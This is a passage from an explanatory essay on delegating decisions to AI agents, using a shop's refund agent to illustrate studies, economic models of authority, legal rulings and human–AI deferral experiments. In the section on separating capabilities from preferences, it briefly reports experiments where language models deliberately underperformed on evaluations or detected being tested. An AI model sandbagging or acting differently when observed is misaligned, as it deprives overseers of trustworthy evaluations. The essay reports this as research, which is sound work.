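Suppose the manager raises the limit to $500. The agent now decides another 35 claims a day, averaging $250 each. By the formula above, each costs $10.15 on average if delegated and $8 if she decides it, so the shop loses about $75 a day by delegating them. This optimistically assumes that the agent judges large claims as well as small ones. Its record on $30 spatulas is weak evidence of how well it would judge a claim for a $450 mixer under warranty, so she needs to appraise the agent again. The incentives change too, because a false claim is now worth five times as much to a dishonest customer. She could check every claim above $140 before the agent pays, but then she would be making those decisions again, with the agent only advising her.

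Now suppose the limit stays at $100 but the return period changes every week of the holiday season. The agent's past results become a poorer guide, since a decision that was right one week may be wrong the next. Maintaining a common understanding also takes more work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that fixed checks suit stable settings, while uncertain ones need people to step in as problems arise. The manager could tell the agent to stop and ask whenever a claim depends on the return period, and still let it decide about lost parcels. But the change can also make the agent the better proxy, if it reads the new policy every morning while her staff work from memory.

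Evening checks stop working if the decisions cannot be observed. If the log records only the amount paid, for example, the manager has to gather the evidence and judge a claim again from the beginning, which takes far more than six minutes. A fuller log may not solve the problem, because what an agent retrieves can differ from what affects its judgement. *Reading Is Not Using* calls this difference the *retrieval–integration gap*. According to the study, people trust agentic artefacts on the basis of intermediate steps. The manager can test for the gap by submitting the same complaint twice, with the purchase date first inside the return period and then outside it. If the decision doesn't change, the agent probably isn't using the date. When even this test is impossible, a limit such as a daily cap of $5,000 still restricts the loss.

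### Svensson and Keller's interviews

Real delegations are more complicated than the shop example. Svensson and Keller interviewed their 17 students for between 68 and 117 minutes each, soon after the students' software projects had been examined for the course. They sorted passages from the transcripts into the framework's categories and looked for categories that repeatedly interacted. They did not code anything that fell outside the framework, so the study can show how the framework's parts combine but not whether any are missing.

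They found five recurring dynamics.

1. *Common understanding grew and shrank.* The students learned from ChatGPT's explanations, but ChatGPT lost track of a project once the conversation exceeded its token limit. It knew more about programming in general, while the students knew more about their own projects. They had to keep reminding it, and sometimes they avoided delegating because of the effort. They also struggled when they asked for code beyond their own understanding, because they couldn't check it.
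2. *Perceived performance affected willingness to delegate.* Students handed over more of the kinds of work that ChatGPT had done well. They held back on faults that involved several software components, where they expected a lot of explaining and little success.
3. *Delegation reduced mental effort.* Students found it easier to read code than to write it, and some could work for longer. Several felt that they had become lazy.
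4. *Success increased confidence.* Students took on problems they would previously have thought too hard. The researchers report that this sense of self-reliance extended to situations without the tool.
5. *Students broke ChatGPT's "thought loops".* When it kept repeating failed suggestions, a student could propose something else. Even a wrong idea could help by getting it onto another track.

The second dynamic is the feedback loop from outcome to appraisal. The fourth shows that this loop can also change how the delegator sees herself. Her new view may be inaccurate, as the students became more confident but nobody measured whether their skills had also improved. A student who overrates herself after a run of successes starts the next comparison with too high an estimate of her own ability.

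Students made all the recurring appraisals. They judged how fast ChatGPT was and whether it could do the task, tailor its answer to their case, understand plain language and explain itself. In distribution, decision rights passed only from students to ChatGPT. Coordination was slightly more mutual, because ChatGPT occasionally asked for clarification. This result is consistent with the chatbots of 2023, which waited for a prompt, but it is also partly due to the method, because the researchers interviewed only the students, who could not know whether ChatGPT had appraised them.

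The study is hard to generalise from, and not only because the sample was small and the teacher did the interviews. All the students were volunteers from one course, which had encouraged them to use these tools. Where an assignment banned writing code by hand, a student's delegation is not evidence of willingness. One student supplied six of the thirteen quotations in the results, including at least one for each of the five dynamics, so the evidence may be weaker than the 17 interviews suggest. Svensson and Keller argue that experienced developers would show the same kinds of dynamics, even if those developers' results differed.

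### What coding agents add

Later studies of much more capable software allow a partial check. A coding agent can search a whole project, change files and run commands, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 mostly returned text for the student to use. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions that some 235,000 people ran with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026.

Distribution has become more elaborate than it was among the Swedish students, who mostly handed tasks over outright. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four forms of oversight, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Developers configured the agent before giving it a task (a priori control), planned the work with it (co-planning), watched it run (real-time monitoring) and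 examined the result (post hoc review). In the framework's terms, the first is distribution by rules, the second is close to negotiation, and the other two are coordination. The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, another case of trusting intermediate evidence.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, add a second route for feedback. They watched 19 experienced developers spend about 40 minutes on their own tasks, then asked them to draw how they supervised their agents. They used the drawings and observations to derive seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. In the last stage, a developer turns guidance that she keeps repeating into something the agent can reuse. Baird and Maruping's loop runs mainly through the delegator's appraisal, whereas updating assets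 changes the proxy's endowments or rules. This changes the terms of the next handover even if the delegator's opinion of the agent stays the same. The manager does this when, after a third argument about scratched pans, she adds a rule about scratches to the agent's instructions. Park and colleagues showed participants an older five-stage model of supervision before they drew, which may have influenced the drawings.

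The largest of these studies, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), tests the relative importance of the framework's parts. It surveyed users of coding agents and kept 203 of 583 responses after removing careless, duplicate and automated ones. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Task attributes may still matter, because some of the other 70% could come from developers differing in which activities they give agents more autonomy. Relative appraisal predicts such differences, because a developer who is bad at writing tests has more reason to delegate that work than one who is good at it. The survey can't separate these differences from measurement error.

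Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and used no more safeguards than other developers. Developers who checked the agent's code carefully didn't reliably check its actions carefully. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a privileged command, without a close look. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference too small to mean much.

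The same survey gives mixed evidence on whether lessons carry over through the feedback loop. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the rest. But developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users hear about more problems, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported and from a single point in time, so they cannot show that anyone's behaviour changed after a failure.

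Coordination also takes more effort than the students' reports suggest. Wu and colleagues found that 83% of respondents thought agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The Swedish students found reading code a relief, but the activity that most developers in the survey rated as demanding was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. The difference may come from the amount of code, since an agent can change dozens of files at once. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible. The framework covers the first two through distribution and observability, but has no attribute for reversibility.

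Usage records show appraisal changing with experience. In Anthropic's summary of its Claude Code data, which CFA UK reposted, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. They seem to coordinate differently, stepping in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. Growing trust is only one explanation, since people who kept using the agent may have liked it from the start.

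The same data weaken the view that delegation runs only one way. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, whereas the students had seen ChatGPT ask for clarification only occasionally. Asking a question is a form of coordination, but it may also return a decision to the person, as when the agent asks which of two customer records to delete.

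### Where the parts are hard to separate

A model's capabilities and preferences come from the same training, and an observer usually sees only its behaviour. Suppose the refund agent refuses far more claims written in Portuguese than in English. It may read Portuguese badly (a capability problem), or it may have learned to treat foreign claims as suspect (a preference problem). The manager needs to know which, because a translation tool would fix the first and new instructions might fix the second. She could ask the agent to summarise the Portuguese claims in English, and accurate summaries would show that it can read them.

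Poor summaries would be harder to interpret. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites experiments in which language models deliberately performed below their ability on evaluations, or detected that they were being tested. This happened in controlled settings, and a refund agent has no obvious reason to underperform. But because it could, failing a task doesn't prove that a model is incapable of it, although succeeding does show that it is capable.

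Assets and preferences are also hard to tell apart on the human side. Svensson and Keller count the students' knowledge and confidence as assets, but also as part of their preferences. If a more confident student delegates less, it could be because she rates her own ability more highly or because she has a stronger preference for doing the work herself. Interviewers could ask her which it was only if their questions distinguished between the two.

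Distribution and coordination overlap in time. Setting a rule at the start belongs to distribution, and changing it later belongs to coordination. This division works for the manager, who sets a limit in January and revises it in March, but it works badly for a coding agent that asks permission forty times in an afternoon, because each approval gives the agent a small decision right in the middle of the task. Researchers who study such agents have to define the handover before they sort their data, or two of them may classify the same approval under different mechanisms.

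The framework includes both task complexity and situational complexity, and both cover change over time. A refund policy that changes every week, for example, makes the task more complex and the situation less stable, so an analyst who records it under both headings will count the same change twice.

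## Which rights pass, and who stays responsible

The right to decide refunds up to $100 covers several steps, and the kitchenware manager can delegate some of them and keep the others. Economists divided decisions this way when they studied large companies, whose managers mostly spend other people's money.

### Four steps in one decision

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how organisations survive when the people who make decisions bear little of the resulting gain or loss. They split a decision into four steps, and the shop could delegate any one without the others.

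| Step | Meaning | The agent's job if the shop delegates only this step |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating proposals | Read the complaint and propose a refund of $60 |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals go ahead | Approve or reject refunds that staff propose |
| Implementation | Carrying out the approved proposals | Send the money once the manager has decided |
| Monitoring | Measuring how well the decision-makers perform, and rewarding them | Look for mistakes in the refunds staff paid last month |

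Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation *decision management*, and ratification and monitoring *decision control*. They hypothesise that when managers don't bear the financial results of their decisions, organisations survive by giving decision management and decision control to different people. An owner who runs a small firm can do both because she bears the financial results herself.

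An AI agent loses no money when it makes a mistake, and giving it shares wouldn't change that. The hypothesis therefore suggests letting the agent propose and pay refunds while somebody else approves and checks them. Under the $100 rule, however, the agent proposes, approves and pays small claims, and the manager has only her evening checks. The rule can still be sensible, because having the manager approve a $30 refund would cost more than it saved. Fama and Jensen also weigh the cost of control against the losses it prevents. Their theory explains organisations of people with conflicting interests, so it is weaker evidence about software.

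The shop could have a second AI agent approve the first one's proposals. But if both run on the same model, they may misread a complaint in the same way, and separating proposal from approval would then add little protection.

Some authority passes to an agent before anyone makes a proposal. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) lists situation assessment, the interpretation and ranking of incoming information, among the stages that companies delegate to agents. If the refund agent also sorts the shop's email, a complaint that it files under "feedback" never leads to a proposed refund, so nobody gets to approve or reject one.

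Trumpler and colleagues also distinguish an agent's authority (what it may decide) from its autonomy (how independently it decides in practice). An agent that may settle any claim up to $100 but consults a clerk about each one has plenty of authority but little autonomy. They tested their measure of autonomy in a simulated supply chain and found that it was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped companies far from the final customer and harmed those close to the customer. The simulation can't settle how much autonomy a real shop should allow, but it doesn't support the idea that more is always better.

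### Formal and real authority

A manager can keep the right to approve every refund and still lose control of refunds. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision.

In one model, a boss and a subordinate both investigate possible projects. The boss learns what they are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by working harder. An informed boss picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss approves his proposal, because choosing for herself might turn out worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of decisions.

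Suppose the manager insists on approving all 200 of the day's claims but has time to investigate only 20, so *E* is 0.1. If the agent reaches an informed view on 90% of claims, it effectively decides 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9), even though she approves every one.

Aghion and Tirole show that this rubber-stamping can be the boss's best choice if the subordinate's interests are close enough to her own. It becomes more common when she has too much to supervise or the decision is urgent. Similarly, some users of Anthropic's coding agent may know less about a command than the agent does and reasonably let it proceed, which is another possible explanation for the high approval rate Anthropic reported. It would help to know how often users understood a request well enough to refuse it. Laws that require human oversight face the same difficulty, because a signature is evidence only of formal authority.

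Real authority can also pass without anyone deciding to delegate it. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) describes how this happens in a billing department. At first, the software drafts replies and a person sends them. Then somebody adds a one-click send button, and speed targets reward staff who click it quickly. The formal rules haven't changed, but accepting the draft has become the easiest thing to do.

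### Delegating to a biased expert

Delegating to a proxy can benefit the delegator even when the proxy wants something different. In the economic theory that Bengt Holmström founded, in works such as *On the Theory of Delegation*, the proxy knows something that the delegator doesn't, and she may gain more from its knowledge than she loses from its bias.

Suppose that the right refund for a faulty product is a share of its price, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can work out the right share from the customer's photographs, but the manager can't. However, the agent always wants to pay *b* = 0.2 too much, so it pays 50% of the price when 30% is right. (For simplicity, it can pay more than the full price.) The manager's loss is the square of the error, which makes underpaying as bad as overpaying and large errors disproportionately bad. She can choose among four rules:

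| Rule | Average loss | Typical error (root mean square), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Always refund 50% | 0.083 | 29 |
| The agent advises and the manager decides | 0.061 | 25 |
| The agent decides | 0.040 | 20 |
| The agent decides, up to 80% of the price | 0.029 | 17 |

The fixed refund ignores the agent's knowledge, and its loss is the variance of the right share, 1/12.

Advice does only a little better, because in the theory the agent reports strategically. If the manager believed its figures, the agent would overstate the right share by 20 points, and if she subtracted 20 points, it would add 20 more. In the standard model of advice, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, only a vague report is credible when the bias is this large. The agent can say whether the right share is below or above 10%, and the manager then pays 5% if it is below and 55% if it is above.

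With full delegation, the agent is always wrong by *b*, so the loss is *b*², or 0.040. Full delegation beats the fixed refund if *b*² is less than 1/12, or a bias below about 0.29.

The best cap is 1 − *b*, or 80% of the price. When the right share is below 60%, the agent still overpays by 20 points. Above 60%, it pays 80%, which is the average right share among those claims. The loss falls to *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or about 0.029. The cap also makes it worth delegating to agents with much more bias, since capped delegation beats the fixed refund until *b* reaches 0.5. At that point, the cap is 50% and the agent pays everyone the same.

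*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that delegating a decision is better than keeping it and taking advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the delegator's uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the delegator worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An agent that expects refusals has a reason to propose whatever will get approved, which makes its proposals less informative. A cap differs from a veto in that the delegator sets it before seeing the proposal.

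Delegation's advantage over advice also depends on whether the refund amount can vary. If the only options were to pay in full or refuse, a manager who knew nothing else could get the same result by following the agent's advice.

In practice she won't know *b* exactly. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, studied a delegator in this position who cannot use payments to influence the proxy. If she dislikes large errors strongly enough, her best policy is a single cap, whatever the proxy's bias. Otherwise she does better by offering a choice of terms and learning from what the proxy picks. In the refund example, if *b* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best single cap is about 78%.

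The example's result depends heavily on how the manager measures loss. On a $100 item, the average overpayment is $20 for the agent without the cap, $12 for the agent with it, and zero for the fixed refund. A finance director who looked only at the total would choose the fixed refund, although it gives many customers the wrong amount.

### How far the analogy holds

An employee might overpay because he dislikes angry phone calls or is friends with a customer. An AI agent has no wage or career, so its bias is a mismatch between the objective its developers trained into it and the manager's objective. The manager can't correct this with a bonus.

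This matters less than it might seem, because Aghion and Tirole's main model assumes a subordinate who doesn't respond to money, and Tanner's model also rules out payments. Both models examine what a delegator can achieve by adjusting discretion alone, as the manager must.

Other results transfer less well to AI agents. Aghion and Tirole argue that a subordinate investigates more when the boss can't overrule him, but there is little reason to think an AI agent reads photographs more carefully because nobody will review its decision. The case against advice also depends on the proxy adjusting its reports to get its way. If the refund agent always overestimates by 20 points, the manager can subtract 20 from every figure and lose nothing, which beats all four rules in the table. She would have to measure the error on old claims, since it may differ between lost parcels and broken pans, and later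 training could change it.

The manager can also rewrite the agent's instructions, but only within limits that another company sets. Taejin Park (2026) calls this *stacked delegation* in *Behavioural feasible set*. The shop delegates its judgement to a model whose vendor has already decided which recommendations it will readily give by training it. The shop can change the prompts and the workflow, but not that training.

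Park tested how far prompts could move a model's recommendations, using 20 business decisions with two options each. He compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, which vendors use partly to make models safe and honest. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, but Park could not compare them with versions from before alignment training, so he had only indirect evidence of the cause.

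He also calculates how far a model's behaviour must shift before it stops favouring its usual option. He measures the distance between two sets of probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model chooses an option with probability *p* under a neutral prompt, the distance to even odds is

½ ln(0.5 / *p*) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − *p*))

This gives 0.51 when *p* is 0.90 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.99, so a strong default is much harder to reverse. The formula doesn't show how far any particular prompt can move a model, so the manager would have to test that. Some rigidity also helps her, because the same training that makes an agent hard to redirect may stop a dishonest customer from talking it into a refund.

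### Delegation rights

So far the shop has delegated its own decisions. But a customer may have an agent too, and might want it to log in to her account and claim a refund for a cracked bowl. The shop could object that its terms require a person to fill in the form.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose giving account holders a qualified right to do this. They define a delegation right as a "revocable, identity-preserving, scope-limited, and mode-specific" authority to have an automated proxy use privileges that the account holder already has. *Revocable* means that the customer can end the agent's access without closing her account. *Identity-preserving* means that she remains the customer and the agent acts on her behalf. *Scope-limited* means that the agent can do only what she has authorised and could do herself, so if she has 30 days to return the bowl, so does the agent.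 *Mode-specific* means that the right concerns only how she uses the account, by hand or through software.

These limits distinguish a delegation right from similar digital rights. Transferring an account would give it a new owner, which delegation does not. Data portability lets the customer take her purchase history elsewhere but doesn't let an agent act inside the account. Access through an API, the interface a platform offers to other programs, depends on the platform's permission, while a delegation right starts with the customer's permission.

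A revocable right is weaker than the formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's model, where a boss who delegates can no longer overrule the subordinate. The customer's agent has real authority while it works. The customer can withdraw that authority at any time, but doing so may not undo what the agent has already done.

Zhang and Xu use an economic model to ask who should have the final say over such agents. If the platform can block agents at will, customers and developers invest less in making them work well, because the platform could later shut them out or demand a share of the gains. This is the effect on initiative that Aghion and Tirole describe, applied to the people who build and set up the agent. If customers have the final say, developers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu prefer *certified delegation*, which bars a platform from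 refusing an agent merely for being automated if the agent meets published standards for authorisation, logging and security.

They call their simulations illustrative, so the results don't show that certification would work in practice. They also expect the right standard to vary. A shopping agent, as in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, mostly saves its user time, though it may also disrupt the platform's advertising and fraud checks. An agent inside a messaging account, as in the dispute between WeChat and Doubao, reads messages from people who never authorised it.

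### What a delegation contract contains

Inside a company, managers can write the terms down in a delegation contract. Jonny Holmström's version is an internal record and not a legal agreement, so it doesn't matter whether software can accept a duty. People sign it, and the agent doesn't. It covers six matters, which he illustrates with an agent that answers questions about bills:

- *Purpose.* The agent answers standard billing questions, which is much narrower than "help with customer support".
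- *Permissions.* It may send a standard message about an invoice's status and update a routing code. It may not waive fees or change payment terms.
- *Evidence.* Before sending anything, it needs the invoice record, an approved policy text and a match in the ledger.
- *Escalation.* It stops and calls a person if records conflict or a customer mentions hardship or fraud.
- *Autonomy.* In tier 1 it only advises. In tier 2 it acts when a case passes set checks, and in tier 3 it completes a defined class of cases without prior approval.
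- *Recertification.* Managers approve the arrangement again after a change of model, prompt or policy, or after an incident.

The tiers correspond roughly to Fama and Jensen's steps. In tier 1, managers delegate initiation to the agent. In tier 2, managers in effect ratify a class of cases in advance, and the agent carries out those that fit. In tier 3, the agent also ratifies individual cases, and people still do the monitoring. Holmström treats each move up a tier as a new decision that needs its own evidence, because an agent that drafts good replies may still be bad at recognising which customers shouldn't get a standard reply.

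He offers the contract as a management tool and reports no trial of whether it reduces mistakes. Its value probably depends on how much of it the company builds into the software. For example, denying the agent write access to the fee records enforces the rule "Never waive a fee" even when the agent misunderstands it. If the agent has that access, the rule is merely an instruction.

### Task, accountability, liability and blame

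A contract like this can name the person who answers for the agent, but "responsible" has several meanings, which can apply to different parties. Suppose the refund agent misreads a date and refuses a valid $80 claim.

The agent was *responsible* for doing the task. The manager is *accountable*, meaning she has to explain the refusal to the shop's owner and put it right. The company is *liable* because it legally owes the customer $80. *Blame* is a moral judgement that depends on fault. The manager may deserve it if she ignored a dozen similar complaints, but perhaps nobody does if everyone took reasonable care.

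Delegation transfers the task, but the other three don't automatically transfer with it. In Holmström's scheme, human managers stay accountable even for steps they didn't carry out. Park points out that managers may then have to answer for a tendency they can't control because only the vendor can change it.

For agents that operate customers' accounts, Zhang and Xu suggest assigning legal responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent or control the risk. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions the account holder didn't authorise, missing logs and "unsafe automation", among other failures. The platform would be responsible for arbitrarily shutting out certified agents, the certifier for grossly negligent reviews, and the account holder for deliberate misuse, such as fraudulent instructions. Zhang and Xu present this as a sensible principle and don't derive it from their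 model. It leaves unclear who is responsible in the common case where an agent stays within its authorisation but makes an honest mistake, such as buying the wrong printer. The account holder hasn't misused the agent, and the provider is at fault only if "unsafe automation" includes poor judgement.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that for some machines there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible. His argument can be set out in steps:

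1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns can change its own behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
3. So neither of them is responsible for what it then does.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Society must therefore stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

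Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while in use. The model behind an AI agent often stays fixed between updates, but the agent's behaviour still varies with its instructions, its records and what customers type, so the second step applies to it fairly well.

The first step is more doubtful, because people can be responsible for risks as well as for particular events. If the manager has measured her agent's error rate, she can predict roughly how many claims it will get wrong each day, though not which ones. She chose to run it anyway, and she controls its limits. We hold dog owners responsible for bites on similar grounds, even when they couldn't have predicted the particular bite.

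Those who think there is a responsibility gap can answer that this works only for known kinds of error. Suppose the agent passed every reasonable test and then began refusing customers whose names contained an accent. The manager accepted some risk, but could hardly have accepted this one. The philosopher Deborah Johnson replies in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap would result from human choices, not from the technology itself. People decide whether to release a system they don't understand, and they can decide beforehand who will be responsible for its unexpected behavior.

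This reply is convincing for accountability and liability, which institutions can assign without finding fault. An employer, for example, often has to pay for an employee's careless mistake even if the employer did nothing wrong. The reply is less convincing for blame, because writing the manager's name on a form doesn't make her guilty. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher uses the term *retribution gap* for this problem, in which people want a culpable person to punish and there may not be one.

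Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes gaps in culpability, in moral accountability (being able to explain one's conduct to others), in public accountability (officials answering to the public) and in active responsibility (people recognising a duty to prevent harm). A log of the agent's reasons may help the manager explain a refusal without making anyone culpable for it. Matthias's argument is strongest for culpability, when an agent causes harm that careful people had no reason to expect.

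### Two rulings

Two North American cases show what happens when a company relies on a gap of this kind in a legal dispute.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot's mistake. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay the difference and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

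The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt could reasonably rely on it without checking another page. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

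The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it is only indirectly about delegation, because the chatbot gave information and had no right to grant a refund. It does suggest that an internal delegation contract may be a poor defence against a customer's claim. The contract might forbid the agent to describe company policy, but that matters little if the customer read the agent's description on the company's own site and never saw the rule.

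*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a US federal court in California, concerns software that plays a larger part in the decision. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's hiring software, and received rejections. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the judge let much of the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' *agent* in the legal sense. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to the software the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others, which people traditionally do. The judge contrasted this with a simple tool such as a spreadsheet.

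The ruling decided only that the claim could go forward, not that Workday had discriminated. The judge drew much the same line as Baird and Maruping, between software that a person uses and software that takes part in the decision. The legal agent was the company rather than its program, as one would expect if software can take on a task but can't be held responsible for it. The theory did not release the employers from liability. If other courts adopt it, a company that delegates decisions to a vendor's software will share its liability with the vendor.

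## When delegating a decision improves it

A company that stays liable for what its software decides needs to know which decisions the software will get right more often than its staff. The cost comparison behind the kitchenware shop's break-even point of about $140 also works for a single case. Delegating it is worthwhile when

*v* × (*q* − *p*) > *c*

Here *p* is the delegator's chance of deciding the case correctly, *q* is the proxy's chance on the same case, *v* is the loss from a wrong decision, and *c* is the loss from passing the case on. If delegating saves time, *c* can be negative.

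The shop's error rates were averages, though. The manager may be almost certain about one $90 claim and guessing about the next, and she can't use her average accuracy to decide which to keep. She needs a rough estimate of *p* and *q* for each claim.

### Sorting a hundred cases

Suppose an AI decides 95% of 70 easy cases correctly but only 45% of 30 hard ones. On average, it gets 66.5 + 13.5 = 80 of the 100 cases right. A person who is right 70% of the time on both kinds would get 70 right alone.

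If the AI keeps the easy cases and passes on the hard ones, she gets 21 of the hard ones right instead of the AI's 13.5, and the pair gets 87.5 right in total. The pair does better than the AI alone, even though she is weaker than the AI overall.

Now suppose that she does the delegating. She also keeps 30 cases, but she can't tell which are hard, so she picks them at random. She gets 21 of hers right, and the AI gets 80% of the other 70 right, which is 56. The total is 77, below the 80 that the AI would get alone. Each party handles as many cases as before, so the drop of 10.5 from the previous total is due entirely to which cases each one takes. The pair would beat the AI alone if more than half of the cases she kept were hard, but a random choice gives her only 30%.

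Whether it is worth passing hard cases to her depends on how much a mistake would cost. On a hard case, her chance of being right is 25 percentage points higher than the AI's. If her time costs $3 a case, passing it to her is worth the money only when a mistake would cost more than $12.

Machine-learning researchers train models to do this kind of sorting, which they call *learning to defer*. The training data include the correct answer to each past case and the human expert's decision. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), scored the whole system, counting the model's mistakes on the cases it kept and the expert's mistakes on the cases it handed over. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treated "defer" as one more answer the model could give. If all mistakes are equally serious and deferring carries no penalty,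 the ideal model hands over a case whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

A cruder system hands over every case when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. This works in the example because the person is equally good at everything. If she got only 30% of the hard cases right, the AI would hand her cases it should keep. A model that has learned to defer can avoid this mistake, but only if it has enough records of her past decisions. Those records may be useless when somebody else takes over her job.

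### The image experiments

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared delegation from humans to AI and from AI to humans in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. An open manuscript of the article is available under the title *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*.

The task was to classify 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each photograph, participants chose among ten classes, such as poodle, boxer and Siberian husky, with 13 example pictures of each. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image-recognition network that gives every class a score, which can be read as the probability that the class is correct. In August 2018, the researchers recruited 449 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each person 50 cents plus 5 cents for every correct answer.

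| Condition | Participants | Who classified the images | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | None | The AI classified them all | 77.0% |
| People alone | 149 | Each person classified them all | 71.7% |
| People delegate | 154 | For each image, the person answered or pressed a button to delegate it | 74.0% |
| AI delegates ("inversion") | 146 | The AI passed on every image whose best score was below 0.717 | 87.0% |

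People who could delegate knew the AI's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers. They earned 5 cents for each correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. They scored about two percentage points higher than people working alone, a difference that could easily be chance, and three points lower than the AI. A participant who delegated all 100 images would have scored 77%, so people's choices about which images to keep lowered the average score.

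When the AI delegated, only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. If every image had gone to whichever party would get it right, the score would have been 89.9%, so inversion came close to the maximum.

Either direction could have reached that maximum, because the two parties made different mistakes. The reported accuracies imply that a typical person was right on about 56% of the images the AI missed, and the AI on about 64% of those the person missed. The two directions differed in how well the delegating party chose which images to hand over. The AI's average confidence score was 0.769 and it got 77 images right, so its confidence was accurate on average. That alone wouldn't have helped it choose, since a network that gave every image a score of 0.77 would be just as accurate on average but couldn't tell which images to delegate. The rise from 77% to 87% is better evidence that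 the AI's scores helped it choose, because it could only happen if people did better than the AI on the low-scoring images.

People in the inversion group classified all 100 images and the researchers applied the threshold afterwards, so nobody actually received work from an AI. The groups can be compared directly because people in each one saw the same images, but the comparison doesn't show how someone would perform if they received only difficult images. It also gives the AI an advantage, because the researchers supplied its delegation rule and set the threshold at people's measured average accuracy, while the people had to come up with a rule themselves. But the exact threshold mattered little, since inversion scored above 84% for every threshold between 0.65 and 0.81.

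In a later experiment, the researchers lowered the resolution of the images, making them harder than the network's training images. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, compared with 48% for people working alone and 51% for people who could delegate. Inversion reached about 63% with the best threshold, which the researchers found after seeing the results, but almost any threshold would have beaten both the AI and people working alone. The AI's scores remained useful for sorting the images even when the AI was wrong nearly half the time.

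### Poor metaknowledge or reluctance?

People might have delegated badly because they disliked handing work to an AI, or because they couldn't tell which images they would get wrong. To find out, Fügener's team ran another experiment in which 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it wished. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every image rated below 4, and the software automatically delegated those images for a third group.

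Advice raised the share of images that people delegated to the AI from 13% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%. Automatic delegation raised accuracy to 77.5%, roughly the AI's own level, so even a good delegation rule did not match the gain the AI achieved by delegating to people.

Participants responded strongly to the advice, though they could have ignored it if they wanted nothing to do with the AI. This counts against *algorithm aversion*, a term Dietvorst and colleagues introduced in 2015 for people's tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. Participants also delegated consistently, passing on the images they felt unsure about and keeping the others.

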